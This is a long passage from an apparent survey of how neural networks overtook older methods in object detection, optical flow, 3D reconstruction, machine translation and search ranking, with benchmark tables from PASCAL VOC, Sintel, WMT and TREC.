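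Deep learning reached products just as quickly. In June 2013, about eight months after the contest results came out, Chuck Rosenberg of Google announced that the company's photo search used networks similar to AlexNet. Later that year the Amsterdam team, entering with its spin-off company Euvision, ran a network on an iPhone 5s that classified two images a second with an error rate of 16.6%, almost equal to that of the previous year's winner.

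### Detection and the problem of small datasets

Participants in the 2012 workshop argued hard about whether the result would carry over to object detection. The standard detection benchmark was PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories, and progress on it had slowed to small gains between 2010 and 2012. The 2012 edition had 5,717 fully annotated training images, about one for every 210 in the ImageNet classification set. A network with 60 million parameters would memorize so few examples. It would also have trouble placing bounding boxes precisely, because AlexNet's upper units each respond to a patch 195 pixels wide.

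In the first ImageNet detection task, in 2013, seven of the eight teams used a convolutional network somewhere, but only four used one as the main detector. The winning entry, from Amsterdam, described candidate boxes with colour SIFT and used a network only to estimate which objects the picture was likely to contain. Its mean average precision was 22.6%, or 19.2% without the network. The best of the four neural detectors, from New York University, was first trained on the classification images and scored 19.4%. A Toronto entry trained only on the detection images scored 11.5%, although the two designs also differed in other ways.

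Girshick and colleagues' R-CNN solved both problems by combining existing methods. Selective search, an existing program, proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to 227 × 227 pixels, runs it through a copy of AlexNet, and takes 4,096 numbers from one of the last layers. A linear classifier for each category uses those numbers to score the region, and a final step discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. In the terms used for speech, this is a partial switch, because the network replaces the older features but R-CNN still uses selective search and linear classifiers.

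Because labels were scarce, the team trained the network in two rounds. The first used ImageNet's 1.2 million images, whose labels identify what is in each picture but not where it is. In the second, called fine-tuning, the team replaced the 1,000-way output layer with a new one for the 20 PASCAL categories plus background. They then continued training on PASCAL regions at a tenth of the original learning rate, so that the new examples would adjust the weights without erasing what the network had already learned. Results on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC show how much each step added.

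| System on PASCAL VOC 2007 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model: sliding HOG templates with movable parts | 33.7% |
| R-CNN with ImageNet training only | 46.2% |
| R-CNN after fine-tuning on PASCAL | 54.2% |
| R-CNN after fine-tuning, with a correction to the box edges | 58.5% |

The second row is the most surprising, because a network trained on another task, with none of its weights adjusted for detection, gave better features than a decade of work on HOG. Most of the improvement came from the convolutional layers. Without fine-tuning, features from the last of them scored 44.2%, although using those alone discards 94% of the network's parameters. Fine-tuning then raised that layer's score by only 3 points and the topmost feature layer's by almost 10. The lower layers had evidently learned features that are useful for photographs in general, while the upper ones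 needed training on the new task.

R-CNN reached 53.3% on VOC 2012, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best, which must therefore have been about 41% or lower. The comparison on VOC 2010 is more controlled, because an Amsterdam system used the same region proposals with SIFT features and a more elaborate classifier. That system scored 35.1%, while R-CNN without the box correction scored 50.2%, so nearly all of the difference must come from the features. R-CNN was slow, however, taking 13 seconds per image on a graphics card.

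R-CNN was published in November 2013 and spread quickly. All 17 detection teams that ImageNet lists for its 2014 contest used a convolutional network, and many of them started from R-CNN. One entry was an undergraduate's summer project built on the published code. The winning score without outside data rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 37.2% in 2014, and Google's GoogLeNet team got 43.9% by pretraining on the classification images. Part of the rise came from additional detection data. Amsterdam's 2013 system scored 22.6% with that year's training set and 26.3% with the larger 2014 set and no other changes. Most of the improvement therefore came from better methods. In 2015 a successor, Faster R-CNN, moved the region proposals into the network as well.

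Deep learning took over object detection about a year after image classification, once researchers found that classification labels could make up for the shortage of detection labels. Optical flow and 3D reconstruction had no comparable source of labels, and their established methods did not need labels.

### Optical flow

For each pixel in a video frame, optical flow gives the distance (u, v) it moves by the next frame. The incumbent approach goes back to Berthold Horn and Brian Schunck in 1981. It assumes that a point keeps its brightness as it moves and that neighbouring pixels move alike, and it searches for the motion that minimizes

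Σ (I_x u + I_y v + I_t)² + α (|∇u|² + |∇v|²)

where I_x and I_y are the changes in brightness across the image, I_t is the change between the frames, and α sets how smooth the motion must be. If brightness rises by 2 units per pixel to the right and a pixel darkens by 6 units between the frames, a motion of 3 pixels to the right makes the first term zero. The formula contains no weights to train, so the method works without a single labeled example.

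People can label a photograph as showing a dog, but they can't mark by hand where each of 400,000 pixels moved between two video frames, so examples for training a network to estimate motion were scarce. The Sintel benchmark took its frames from an animated film, for which exact motion can be computed, but it had only 1,041 training pairs. The first edition of KITTI, a benchmark of street scenes measured with a laser scanner, had 194.

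FlowNet, which Alexey Dosovitskiy, Philipp Fischer and colleagues published in 2015, was the first serious neural attempt at estimating optical flow. The team made 22,872 pairs of training images by pasting computer-drawn chairs onto photographs and moving them. The scores below are average errors in pixels on the harder version of Sintel, which adds blur and fog.

| System | Year | Type | Error (pixels) |
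|---|---|---|---|
| EpicFlow | 2015 | Matching and smoothing, in the older tradition | 6.29 |
| FlowNet | 2015 | Network, finished with an older smoothing step | 7.22 |
| FlowNet 2.0 | 2016 | Network | 5.74 |
| PWC-Net | 2018 | Network | 5.04 |
| RAFT | 2020 | Network | 2.86 |

FlowNet was less accurate than the established method, even when it used that method's smoothing step. Without that step it was much faster, taking a fraction of a second per pair of frames, while EpicFlow took about 16 seconds. FlowNet 2.0 roughly matched the best older systems. PWC-Net narrowly led the ranking on Sintel's harder frames, but on the clean frames its error was 4.39 pixels, compared with 2.53 for MR-Flow, which relied mainly on explicit geometry. Of these networks, only RAFT, by Zachary Teed and Jia Deng, was far ahead on both sets of frames. Neural networks therefore first clearly beat the older methods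 sometime between 2018 and 2020, six to eight years after AlexNet, and by 2025 they held the top of the ranking.

Artificial labels were necessary for this but clearly not sufficient, since FlowNet already had them in 2015. Later networks also adopted the methods of the systems they replaced. PWC-Net shifts one image's features by its current motion estimate before comparing them with the other image's features. RAFT compares every pixel in one image with every pixel in the other, then corrects its estimate over many small steps, much as an optimizer would.

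### 3D reconstruction from photographs

The older method of building a 3D model from a set of photographs depends on geometry that is known exactly. A program finds distinctive points in each photograph, usually with SIFT, and matches them between photographs. It discards matches that no camera movement could produce, then solves for the camera positions C_i and the 3D points X_j together by minimizing

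Σ_{i,j} ‖π(C_i, X_j) − x_ij‖²

x_ij is where point j appears in photograph i, and π calculates where it should appear. This last step is called bundle adjustment. COLMAP, which Johannes Schönberger and Jan-Michael Frahm published in 2016, became the standard program. It is very accurate with many overlapping photographs, and because its equations are already correct, a neural network can hardly improve on them.

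Early neural networks for locating a camera tried to learn the geometry from scratch. PoseNet, by Alex Kendall, Matthew Grimes and Roberto Cipolla (2015), estimated a camera's position and orientation from one photograph of a place it had trained on, to within about 2 metres and 3 degrees outdoors. Systems that matched SIFT points to a 3D model were several times more accurate. In 2019 Torsten Sattler and colleagues found that networks like PoseNet behaved more like a search for the most similar training photograph than a measurement of the camera's position, and that none consistently beat such a search. Networks did better at single steps of the older pipeline, such as finding and matching points, and many groups fed learned matches into the 3D reconstruction program COLMAP.

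COLMAP was weak when matching failed because there were few photographs, little overlap or blank walls. VGGT, which researchers at Oxford and Meta published in March 2025, addresses these cases with a transformer of about 1.2 billion parameters. It takes in all the photographs at once and outputs the cameras, the depth of every pixel and the 3D points in a single pass. Its developers scored camera positions by the share of photograph pairs with an angular error below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds up to 30 degrees in one test and 3 degrees in the other, so higher scores are better.

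| System | Ten frames from house-tour videos, up to 30° | Tourist photographs of landmarks, up to 3° |
|---|---|---|
| COLMAP with SIFT | not reported | 23.6 |
| COLMAP with learned matching | 45.2 | not reported |
| PixSfM: COLMAP refined with learned features | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| VGGT alone | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| VGGT followed by bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 66.4 |

With only ten frames, VGGT wins by a wide margin, and it takes about 0.2 seconds where COLMAP takes 15. At the strict 3-degree limit, the network alone falls behind PixSfM, a refined version of the older pipeline, and refining the network's output with bundle adjustment gives the best result. The reference camera positions in both tests come from geometric programs that had far more photographs or video frames, so the tests show how well each system works with few views but cannot show a network beating geometry when views are plentiful.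 Some of VGGT's training labels also come from such programs, just as older speech recognizers labeled the audio used to train their successors.

The other limit is the number of photographs. VGGT needs about 40 gigabytes of graphics memory for 200 photographs, while COLMAP handles collections of thousands. In 2025, COLMAP was still the usual choice for large or exact 3D models, but networks had taken the lead when there were few photographs or little time.

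## Machine translation

Neural machine translation produced its first competitive result in 2014, and by 2017 almost all the systems in the translation contest were neural. Google had switched its translation service to a neural system before then. For about eight years before 2014, researchers had added neural networks to single parts of the older systems, but the approach that replaced those systems used one network for the whole job. Since about 2023, general language models have been displacing networks trained only to translate.

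### How phrase-based translation works

A phrase-based system learns from parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. A program first works out which words in each pair correspond. It then collects every short run of words whose counterparts also form a run, and counts how often each pairing occurs. If "das Haus" occurs 200 times and is paired with "the house" in 150 of them, the system gives that translation a probability of 0.75.

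To translate a sentence f, the system cuts it into phrases, looks up their translations and tries different orders. It looks for the output e that maximizes

Σ_k λ_k h_k(e, f)

Each h_k is the logarithm of one component's score, and the weights λ_k are tuned on a held-out set of translated sentences. The components include the phrase probabilities, a penalty for reordering phrases and a language model of the kind speech recognizers use. For example, the phrase table might give "starker" a probability of 0.6 of becoming "strong" and 0.2 of becoming "heavy". Translated word for word, "starker Regen" would become "strong rain". But if the language model assigns "heavy rain" 20 times the probability of "strong rain", then with equal weights the correct translation has a relative score of 0.2 × 20 = 4, against 0.6 for "strong rain".

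The language model needs text only in the target language, which is far easier to find than parallel text. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) lists 65 billion words of English web text among the contest's training material. The German–English proceedings of the European Parliament, a standard source of parallel text, held about 53 million English words.

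Phrase-based systems use only a few words of context at a time. *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2017* (Ding, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the last strong ones, from Johns Hopkins University. Its phrases had at most five words, its main language model used sequences of five words, and a phrase could move at most six words. German often puts a verb at the end of a clause, too far away for the system to move it, so the team rearranged the German words by grammatical rules before translating. They also split compound nouns. Much of the work in phrase-based translation went into fixes like these for particular languages.

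### Networks as added parts

Neural networks first entered machine translation through the language model. Around 2006, Holger Schwenk and colleagues used a network that predicted the next word from the previous few. It represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, so what it learned about one word also applied to words like it. The network was too slow to run during the search for translations, so the older system listed its best few hundred or thousand candidates and the network rescored them.

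In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues trained a neural network to score phrase pairs by how likely the target phrase was given the source phrase. Adding that score to a phrase-based system raised its English–French BLEU from 33.3 to 33.9. The same year Jacob Devlin and colleagues at the company BBN trained a network to predict each output word from the preceding output and a window of 11 source words. Adding it to a strong system that already had a neural language model raised Arabic–English BLEU by 3.0 points.

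These were partial switches, like the hybrid in speech recognition. Ding and colleagues showed their limits in a 2017 experiment on two hard language pairs, in which a complete translation network rescored either a list of 500 candidates or a lattice, a compact graph that holds many more.

| System, BLEU on the 2016 test sets | English–Turkish | English–Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 9.2 | 14.1 |
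| Basic neural | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| Phrase-based, 500 candidates rescored | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Phrase-based, lattice rescored | 9.9 | 15.5 |

The combination beats either part alone, so groups kept building such systems. But on the 2017 test sets the rescored lattices scored 10.4 and 16.0, while the best neural systems in the contest scored 18.1 and 20.7. Rescoring can only select from sentences that the phrase-based system generated.

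### One network for the whole task

The encoder-decoder design does without the phrase table. One network, the encoder, reads the source sentence and turns it into numbers. A second, the decoder, writes the translation one word at a time, and each choice depends on the source and on everything written so far:

p(e | f) = Π_t p(e_t | e_1, …, e_{t−1}, f)

Neural translation has no five-word limit, and training adjusts all the network's weights together. In September 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google reported a BLEU score of 34.8 on English–French by combining five such networks. This was the first competitive result for neural translation, since a standard phrase-based system scored 33.3 and the best system on that test set scored 37.0.

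**Attention** solved the problem of long sentences. Sutskever and his co-authors squeezed every sentence, whatever its length, into the same 8,000 numbers. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio, also in September 2014, let the decoder look back at the source instead. The encoder keeps a vector h_j for each source word j. Before writing word t, a small network gives each source word a relevance score s_tj, and the decoder receives a weighted average of the vectors:

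α_tj = exp(s_tj) / Σ_k exp(s_tk), and c_t = Σ_j α_tj h_j

Attention turns scores of 2, 0 and 1 for three source words into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the decoder draws mostly on the first word. Adding attention to otherwise similar networks raised the team's BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, but did not completely fix the weakness on long sentences. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that a neural system outperformed a phrase-based one only on sentences of up to about 60 word pieces. Beyond 80, its translations ended too early and were 14% shorter than the human ones.

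Even with attention, the network scored well below the phrase-based system's 33.3. Most of the remaining gap came from its limited vocabulary. The decoder computes a probability for every word it might write, which takes a lot of computation, so Bahdanau and his co-authors kept only the 30,000 most common words in each language. On test sentences without unknown words, their longest-trained network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6.

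**Subword units** removed the vocabulary limit. Byte-pair encoding, which Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch of Edinburgh adapted to translation in 2015, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. After some 50,000 joins, common words are whole units and rare ones are strings of pieces. Koehn and Knowles cite "choreographiertes", which never occurred in the training text. The network received it as "chore", "ograph" and "iertes" and translated it as "choreographed", while the phrase-based system copied the German word. In their comparison of two German–English systems with equal BLEU scores, the network correctly translated 60.1% of the words absent from its training data and the phrase-based system 53.2%. The network also left out more words, 3,769 of 64,379 against 2,274. Some of its mistakes were also harder to spot.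 In one case it wrote that police stabbed a man, when the German verb meant that they surrounded him.

**Back-translation** let neural networks learn from text that had no translation. A phrase-based system could use billions of words of such text through its language model, but there was no obvious way to use it in an encoder-decoder. The same Edinburgh group used a reverse system to translate ordinary target-language text into the source language, then trained on the result as if it were parallel text. The source side is full of errors, but the target side, which the decoder learns to produce, is genuine. The method needs a large amount of text. When Ding and colleagues back-translated 2 million English sentences for their Chinese–English network, its score fell slightly, from 17.81 to 17.52. In the other direction, with 1.5 million Chinese sentences, the score rose by half a point. They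 attributed part of their gap to the leading systems to the small amount of back-translated data.

### The yearly contest

The WMT shared task, which grew out of a 2006 workshop, gives every team the same news articles to translate. BLEU compares different kinds of system poorly, so the official ranking is based on human judgments. In 2016, annotators ranked up to five anonymous translations of a sentence at a time. According to Bojar and colleagues, 150 annotators produced 569,287 comparisons between pairs of systems that year. The organisers resampled these 1,000 times and treated systems as tied when their ranks overlapped. Annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so small differences in rank mean little.

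The 2014 contest, held in June, came too early for the encoder-decoder papers, but they used its English–French test set as their benchmark. By Koehn's account, only one team entered a purely neural system in 2015. The system, from Montreal, was competitive but behind the best statistical systems. Late that year, a Stanford network won a smaller contest on English–German lecture translation. Editors needed about a quarter fewer changes to correct its output than to correct the output of the best phrase-based system.

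Neural systems won clearly at WMT itself in 2016. Edinburgh's were the best constrained entries, meaning those trained only on text the organisers supplied, or tied for best, in seven of the eight directions they entered. In four of these directions, English to and from Czech and German, they beat all other systems, constrained or not. Edinburgh also entered its older systems that year, including a syntax-based type that adds grammatical structure to phrase pairs, so readers can compare the ranks of three methods from one institution.

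| Direction | Systems ranked | Neural | Syntax-based | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 10 | 1 | 2–5 | 5–7 |
| English to German | 15 | 1 | 3 | 13–14 |
| Romanian to English | 7 | 1–2 | 4–5 | 3 |

A neural system was in the top group in 8 of the 12 translation directions. Of the other four, Finnish to English had Edinburgh's phrase-based system sharing first place, and online services led both Turkish directions. A rule-based program from the company PROMT won English to Russian, although its BLEU score was among the lowest of the competing systems.

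Fully neural systems still came from only a few teams in 2016. The official list contains 102 submissions from 24 institutions, including 16 to a side contest on tuning one given system. Of the other 86, at least 14, or about one in six, were fully neural: eight from Edinburgh, four from New York University and Montreal, and one each from the company MetaMind and the European project Abu-MaTran. The true number may be higher because the list does not label entries by method. The count excludes systems that used a neural network only for rescoring or as one of several voters.

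A year later the proportions had reversed. According to Koehn's survey of the field, almost all 2017 submissions were neural. Some accounts wrongly describe all of them as neural, but Ding and colleagues entered phrase-based systems in 12 directions and syntax-based ones in two, partly to show how far the older method had fallen behind. The gap to the best neural system ranged from 3.2 BLEU points, for Russian and Latvian to English, to 8.3 for English to Turkish. Edinburgh's neural entries were again the best constrained systems, or tied for best, in 11 of 12 directions.

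In 2018 the competition was between different kinds of neural network. The transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, drops the word-by-word recurrence of earlier encoders and uses attention throughout, so a computer can process all the words of a training sentence at once. It beat the previous best English–German result by more than 2 BLEU points, and most of the leading 2018 entries used it.

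Translation therefore took about one year to go from the clear win to majority adoption, as image classification did, though an annual contest gives only a rough measure of the lag. Part of the speed came from shared software. Edinburgh published its training program, Nematus, which Koehn and Knowles used to build their networks, as did the Johns Hopkins team. Groups could also train the networks on the parallel text they had already collected for phrase tables.

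### How much text a network needs

Neural systems took over quickly at WMT partly because of the languages the contest used. Most of the world's languages have little parallel text, and for them the older method kept its lead for longer. Koehn and Knowles measured the effect of data size by training both kinds of system on English–Spanish, starting with 1/1024 of the available text and doubling the amount until they reached the full 385.7 million English words.

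| English words in the training text | Neural, BLEU | Phrase-based, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

Over those ten doublings of the training data, the phrase-based system gained an average of 1.2 points per doubling and the neural system gained almost 3. Koehn and Knowles put the crossover data size, above which the neural system scores higher, at about 15 million words here. The smallest size at which they measured a neural lead was 24.1 million words.

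The curve is steep because a phrase table can use a phrase pair it has seen once, while a network must learn both the target language and its relation to the source from the same few sentences. With too little text, the network learns to write the target language but not to translate the source. Given "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", the network trained on the least data wrote fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. The network trained on 1/64 of the data wrote about a "Syrian strategy" against Obama's re-election, and the one trained on 1/32 translated the phrase correctly.

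The crossover point varies, and 15 million words is too low for the phrase-based system at its best. When Koehn and Knowles gave that system a language model trained on 2 billion words, its score with all the parallel text rose from 28.4 to 30.4, only 0.7 points behind the network. The extra language model should help even more when parallel text is scarce, so this stronger system was almost certainly still ahead of the network at 24.1 million words.

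Which method did better also depended on the kind of text. In a separate German–English experiment, Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based systems on five specialised collections and tested each on its own subject. The neural system scored higher only on software documentation and film subtitles, the two collections with the shortest sentences. Software documentation was also the smallest collection, at 3 million words, while the neural system lost on law, which had 18 million. On unfamiliar subjects it usually did much worse than the phrase-based system. When both were trained on medical text and tested on law, it scored 3.9 against 10.2. Its errors could also be harder to notice. The phrase-based system left German words untranslated in such cases, but the neural system trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls", which gives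 a reader no sign that the translation is wrong.

Better training methods also reduced the amount of data neural systems needed to overtake phrase-based ones. In 2017, Ding and colleagues' basic neural networks for Turkish and Finnish scored below phrase-based systems, while the best neural systems beat those same phrase-based systems by 6 to 8 points. The best systems used back-translation and sometimes more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Sennrich and Biao Zhang gave cleaner evidence in 2019 by adapting a neural network's settings to small datasets. Their network overtook a phrase-based German–English system with about 100,000 words of parallel text and no additional data.

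Rarer languages gained the most from training one network on many languages, because the network can apply what it learns from French and Spanish to a related language with little text. In 2022 Meta released a single model, NLLB, for 200 languages. Phrase tables have no comparable way to share data across languages. Low-resource languages therefore switched to neural translation years after German and Czech, mostly once researchers had found substitutes for their scarce parallel text. Object detection had switched in a similar way, by using labels from image classification.

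### Into products

In August 2016, Bojar and colleagues still described the four online services in the contest as statistical. In late September, Google announced that its Chinese-to-English translations now came from a neural system. By mid-November, it had switched translation between English and eight other languages, covering more than a third of all requests to Google Translate. In human ratings of simple sentences, Google measured about 60% fewer errors with the neural system than with its phrase-based system.

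Koehn and Knowles list two other early users of neural translation in 2016: the translation company Systran, which opened demonstrations for 32 language pairs in October, and the World Intellectual Property Organization, which translates patents. Microsoft introduced neural translation that November. Facebook finished switching to it in August 2017, when its system was handling 4.5 billion translations a day.

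Neural translation entered production within weeks of the 2016 contest, sooner after the clear win than in speech recognition, and before most of the contest's entries were neural. Large companies again had the advantage of more computing power. Google needed about six days on 96 graphics processors to train one English–French model, and it ran the finished system on chips it had designed.

### From translation models to general language models

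A translation network of 2018 learned from sentence pairs and could only translate. A general language model learns to continue text of every kind in many languages, and translates when a user asks. Because it can learn from any text, it avoids the shortage of sentence pairs that back-translation was meant to solve. It can also take in a whole document, so pronouns and technical terms stay consistent across paragraphs.

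The subtitles of WMT's annual findings reflect the shift to large language models (LLMs). The 2023 subtitle was "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". The organisers had added GPT-4 for comparison that year, and it was among the strongest systems in several language pairs but did not lead in all of them. The 2024 subtitle was "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the winning group for most of the 11 pairs.

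By 2025, language models had almost entirely displaced pure encoder-decoders among contest entries. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 teams, 33 of which described their method. Thirty of those used a language model, and the other three entered a pure encoder-decoder. None of the three did well enough in the automatic scoring to reach the human evaluation. Systran, one of the first companies to sell neural translation, entered a fine-tuned language model.

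Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model not specially prepared for the contest, was the best machine or tied for best in 14 of 16 language pairs. In 10 of those, the judges rated it level with or above the professional human translation. Human translators were clearly ahead in some languages with fewer speakers. For English to Icelandic, they scored 87.5 out of 100, Gemini 77.6 and Meta's NLLB 24.1. Scores for English to Maasai, an East African language, are too unreliable to interpret because the human translation got 9.6 and the annotators hardly agreed with one another.

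In the 2025 contest, automatic metrics again disagreed with human judgments, as BLEU had. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair under the automatic metrics, which included language models acting as judges, but human judges placed it lower in most pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suspect the cause was training that rewarded the model for high scores on similar metrics. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate all the submitted systems instead of using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones.

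Contestants in 2026 took the use of language models for granted and were working on how to use them. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe an Amsterdam entry covering all 23 translation directions. A language model writes several translations of each passage, revising as it goes, and other calls to language models compare them in pairs and vote for the best.

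Commercial translation services now trail the general models by a wide margin. Tencent's report *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares them on 20 language pairs from the 2026 contest, using language models to grade the output from 0 to 100. The first column of scores averages the grades from two Chinese models, and the second gives the grades from an OpenAI model.

| System | Type | Chinese graders | OpenAI grader |
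|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | General | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | General | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | General | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | Specialised for translation | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| iFlytek Translator | Commercial service | 60.3 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek's first place in the Chinese column is doubtful because the same model was one of the two graders. The commercial services trail everything ranked above them by at least 14 points under both sets of graders.

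Cost has kept specialised models in use. Translating the main 2025 test set cost the organisers about $251 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than $7 with each of several smaller models. Hy-MT3 uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each word it generates, yet without reasoning it slightly outscored much larger general models on Tencent's combined benchmarks. Extending it from 38 to 102 languages raised its score on 64 lower-resource languages paired with English from 68 to 93.

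Some specialised translation systems start from a general language model and add training on translations. Tencent's 2025 entry had 7 billion parameters and was the best of the small, openly available systems in 10 language pairs. Algharb, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, beat Gemini outright from English to Chinese. Google used a general language model, PaLM 2, to help add 110 languages to Google Translate in June 2024, less than eight years after the service's first neural system.

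## Search, recommendation and time-series forecasting

Neural systems won the machine translation shared task in 2016, and almost every team had switched to them a year later. In search, recommendation and time-series forecasting, researchers published neural methods for years, usually reporting gains, before anyone showed that they reliably beat well-tuned simple methods. The first clear win in search came in 2019. There is no agreed date for recommendation, although large companies were using deep networks by 2016. In forecasting, statistical formulas still match the best neural networks on many kinds of data as of the end of 2026.

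### How keyword search works

BM25, the word-matching formula that search researchers normally use as a baseline, dates from 1994. It gives document d a score for query q:

score(q, d) = Σ_t idf(t) · tf · (k₁ + 1) / (tf + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L))

The sum is over the words t in the query. tf is the number of times t occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, and L is the average document length. The weight idf(t) is higher for rarer words. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a word that occurs in 100,000 has a weight of about 2.3.

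The setting k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a search term stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the score falls for long documents. With the common values of 1.2 and 0.75, one occurrence in a document of average length counts as 1, two count as 1.38 and ten count as 1.96. In a document twice as long, one occurrence counts as 0.71.

BM25 needs no training examples, and an index of which documents contain which words makes it fast on millions of documents. But it matches only exact words, so a page about automobile repair scores zero for "fix my car". RM3, an add-on from 2004, helps by running the query once, adding characteristic words from the top few results, and searching again. It adds three settings, which control how many documents to use, how many words to take, and how much weight to leave on the original query.

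### How tuning one side creates a gain

Five settings are easy to leave at their defaults. In an invented example, a researcher leaves the old ranker at its defaults but tunes the new one. Each ranker has three possible settings, and higher scores are better.

| | Default | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranker, collection A | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| New ranker, collection A | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
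| Old ranker, collection B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| New ranker, collection B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

In a hypothetical comparison, a researcher tries every setting of a new ranker but runs the old one with its default settings. The new ranker wins on collection A by 0.29 to 0.24, a gain of 21%, and ties at 0.26 on collection B, so the researcher publishes only the result on A. Another group later tunes both rankers, and the old one wins by 0.30 to 0.29 on A and by 0.28 to 0.26 on B. Every published number was correct, but the gain came from tuning only the new ranker. The error can spread if the next researcher takes the new ranker's 0.29 as the score to beat and never runs the old one.

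### Weak baselines in search papers

Jimmy Lin's *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018) compares neural models from two papers with tuned baselines on Robust04, a collection of news articles with about 250 judged queries from a 2004 contest. The score is average precision, calculated as in object detection but over a ranked list of documents. One paper reported 0.238 for BM25 and 0.272 for its own best neural model, a gain of 14%. Lin tried 760 combinations of k₁ and b, then tuned RM3 as well, and got 0.299, so the neural model scored 9% below a method from 2004. In the other paper, the best neural model scored 0.2971, and Lin's tuned baseline scored 0.2973.

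Two papers are weak evidence about a whole field, so Lin's group then surveyed the literature. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that reported results on Robust04. In 36 of them, the baseline scored below the median entry of the 2004 contest. In 65, the best new result scored below RM3 at its default settings. Only six papers beat the 2004 winner's score of 0.333, and the highest score, 0.369, came from a 2009 paper.

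Non-neural papers also used weak baselines. By these counts, 8 of the 18 neural papers (44%) had a baseline below the median, as did 28 of the 91 others (31%). Timothy Armstrong and colleagues complained of weak baselines in search research in 2009, when almost none of it was neural.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural rankers improve on a strong baseline. They added five of them to a tuned BM25 with RM3, and only DRMM produced a statistically significant improvement, from 0.303 to 0.315. DRMM's developers had reported twice the gain, from 0.255 to 0.279, over a weaker baseline. The test covers only one software package's versions of the five models. DRMM works mainly by matching words, while three of the others try to match meanings. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few hundred judged queries may be too few for learning meanings.

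Lin limited the criticism to searches without large logs of users' clicks and conceded that search companies could get impressive gains from such logs. Google had launched RankBrain, its first deep learning system for web search, in 2015. Outside researchers could not check what it added, since they had neither the logs nor the system. Deep learning was therefore in use in commercial search before it had clearly won on any public benchmark.

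### The clear win of 2019

The change came within weeks of Lin's essay, when *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) used BERT to reorder the results of a BM25 search. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in a large body of text. BM25 first retrieves 1,000 passages. BERT then reads the query together with each passage, up to 512 word pieces in all, and estimates the probability that the passage is relevant.

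On MS MARCO, a public dataset with about a million real search queries and passages that people had marked as relevant, BM25 scored 16.5, the best system before BERT scored 28.1, and BERT scored 35.8. The score is the average of 1/r across queries, multiplied by 100, where r is the position of the first relevant passage in the top ten.

That BM25 baseline was untuned, the practice Lin had objected to. On a second dataset, built from Wikipedia, a tuned BM25 scored 15.3 against BERT's 33.5, so tuning did not close the gap. Because BERT's original training data included all of Wikipedia, Nogueira and Cho trained a fresh copy for this test on only the half from which the training queries came. After further training on 100,000 question-passage pairs, less than 0.3% of the MS MARCO training set, BERT already beat the previous best system.

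A stricter test followed the same year at TREC, the search contest run by the US standards institute NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest with 367,000 training queries for whole documents and 503,000 for passages. NIST's assessors graded the results from 0 to 3 only after the teams had submitted them, so no team could tune on the test answers. The score, NDCG@10, is the sum of the first ten grades, each divided by log₂(position + 1), as a fraction of the same sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

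| Best entry of each kind, NDCG@10 | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Neural, without a pretrained language model | 0.644 | 0.688 |
| Neural, with a pretrained language model | 0.726 | 0.765 |

Weak baselines cannot explain these gaps. The contest included eight versions of BM25 for each task, four of them tuned. On the document task, tuning raised a version's score by at most 0.05, while the best BERT entry led the best traditional one by 0.165 and did better on 36 of the 43 test queries. The middle row suggests that large training sets and pretraining each contributed about half of the gain on documents, although the entries came from different teams and differed in other ways. Pretraining did not guarantee success, since one group's entry with a pretrained model scored 0.516, just below BM25 at its default settings.

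Of the 75 entries, 53 used neural networks, and 16 of the other 22 were baselines that the organisers had encouraged. By that count, neural methods won clearly and became the majority in the same year. But a contest with "deep learning" in its name attracts neural teams, so neural methods probably became the majority in search as a whole later. In October 2019 Google announced that it was using BERT for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Lin took back his criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), a sequel written a year after the first essay.

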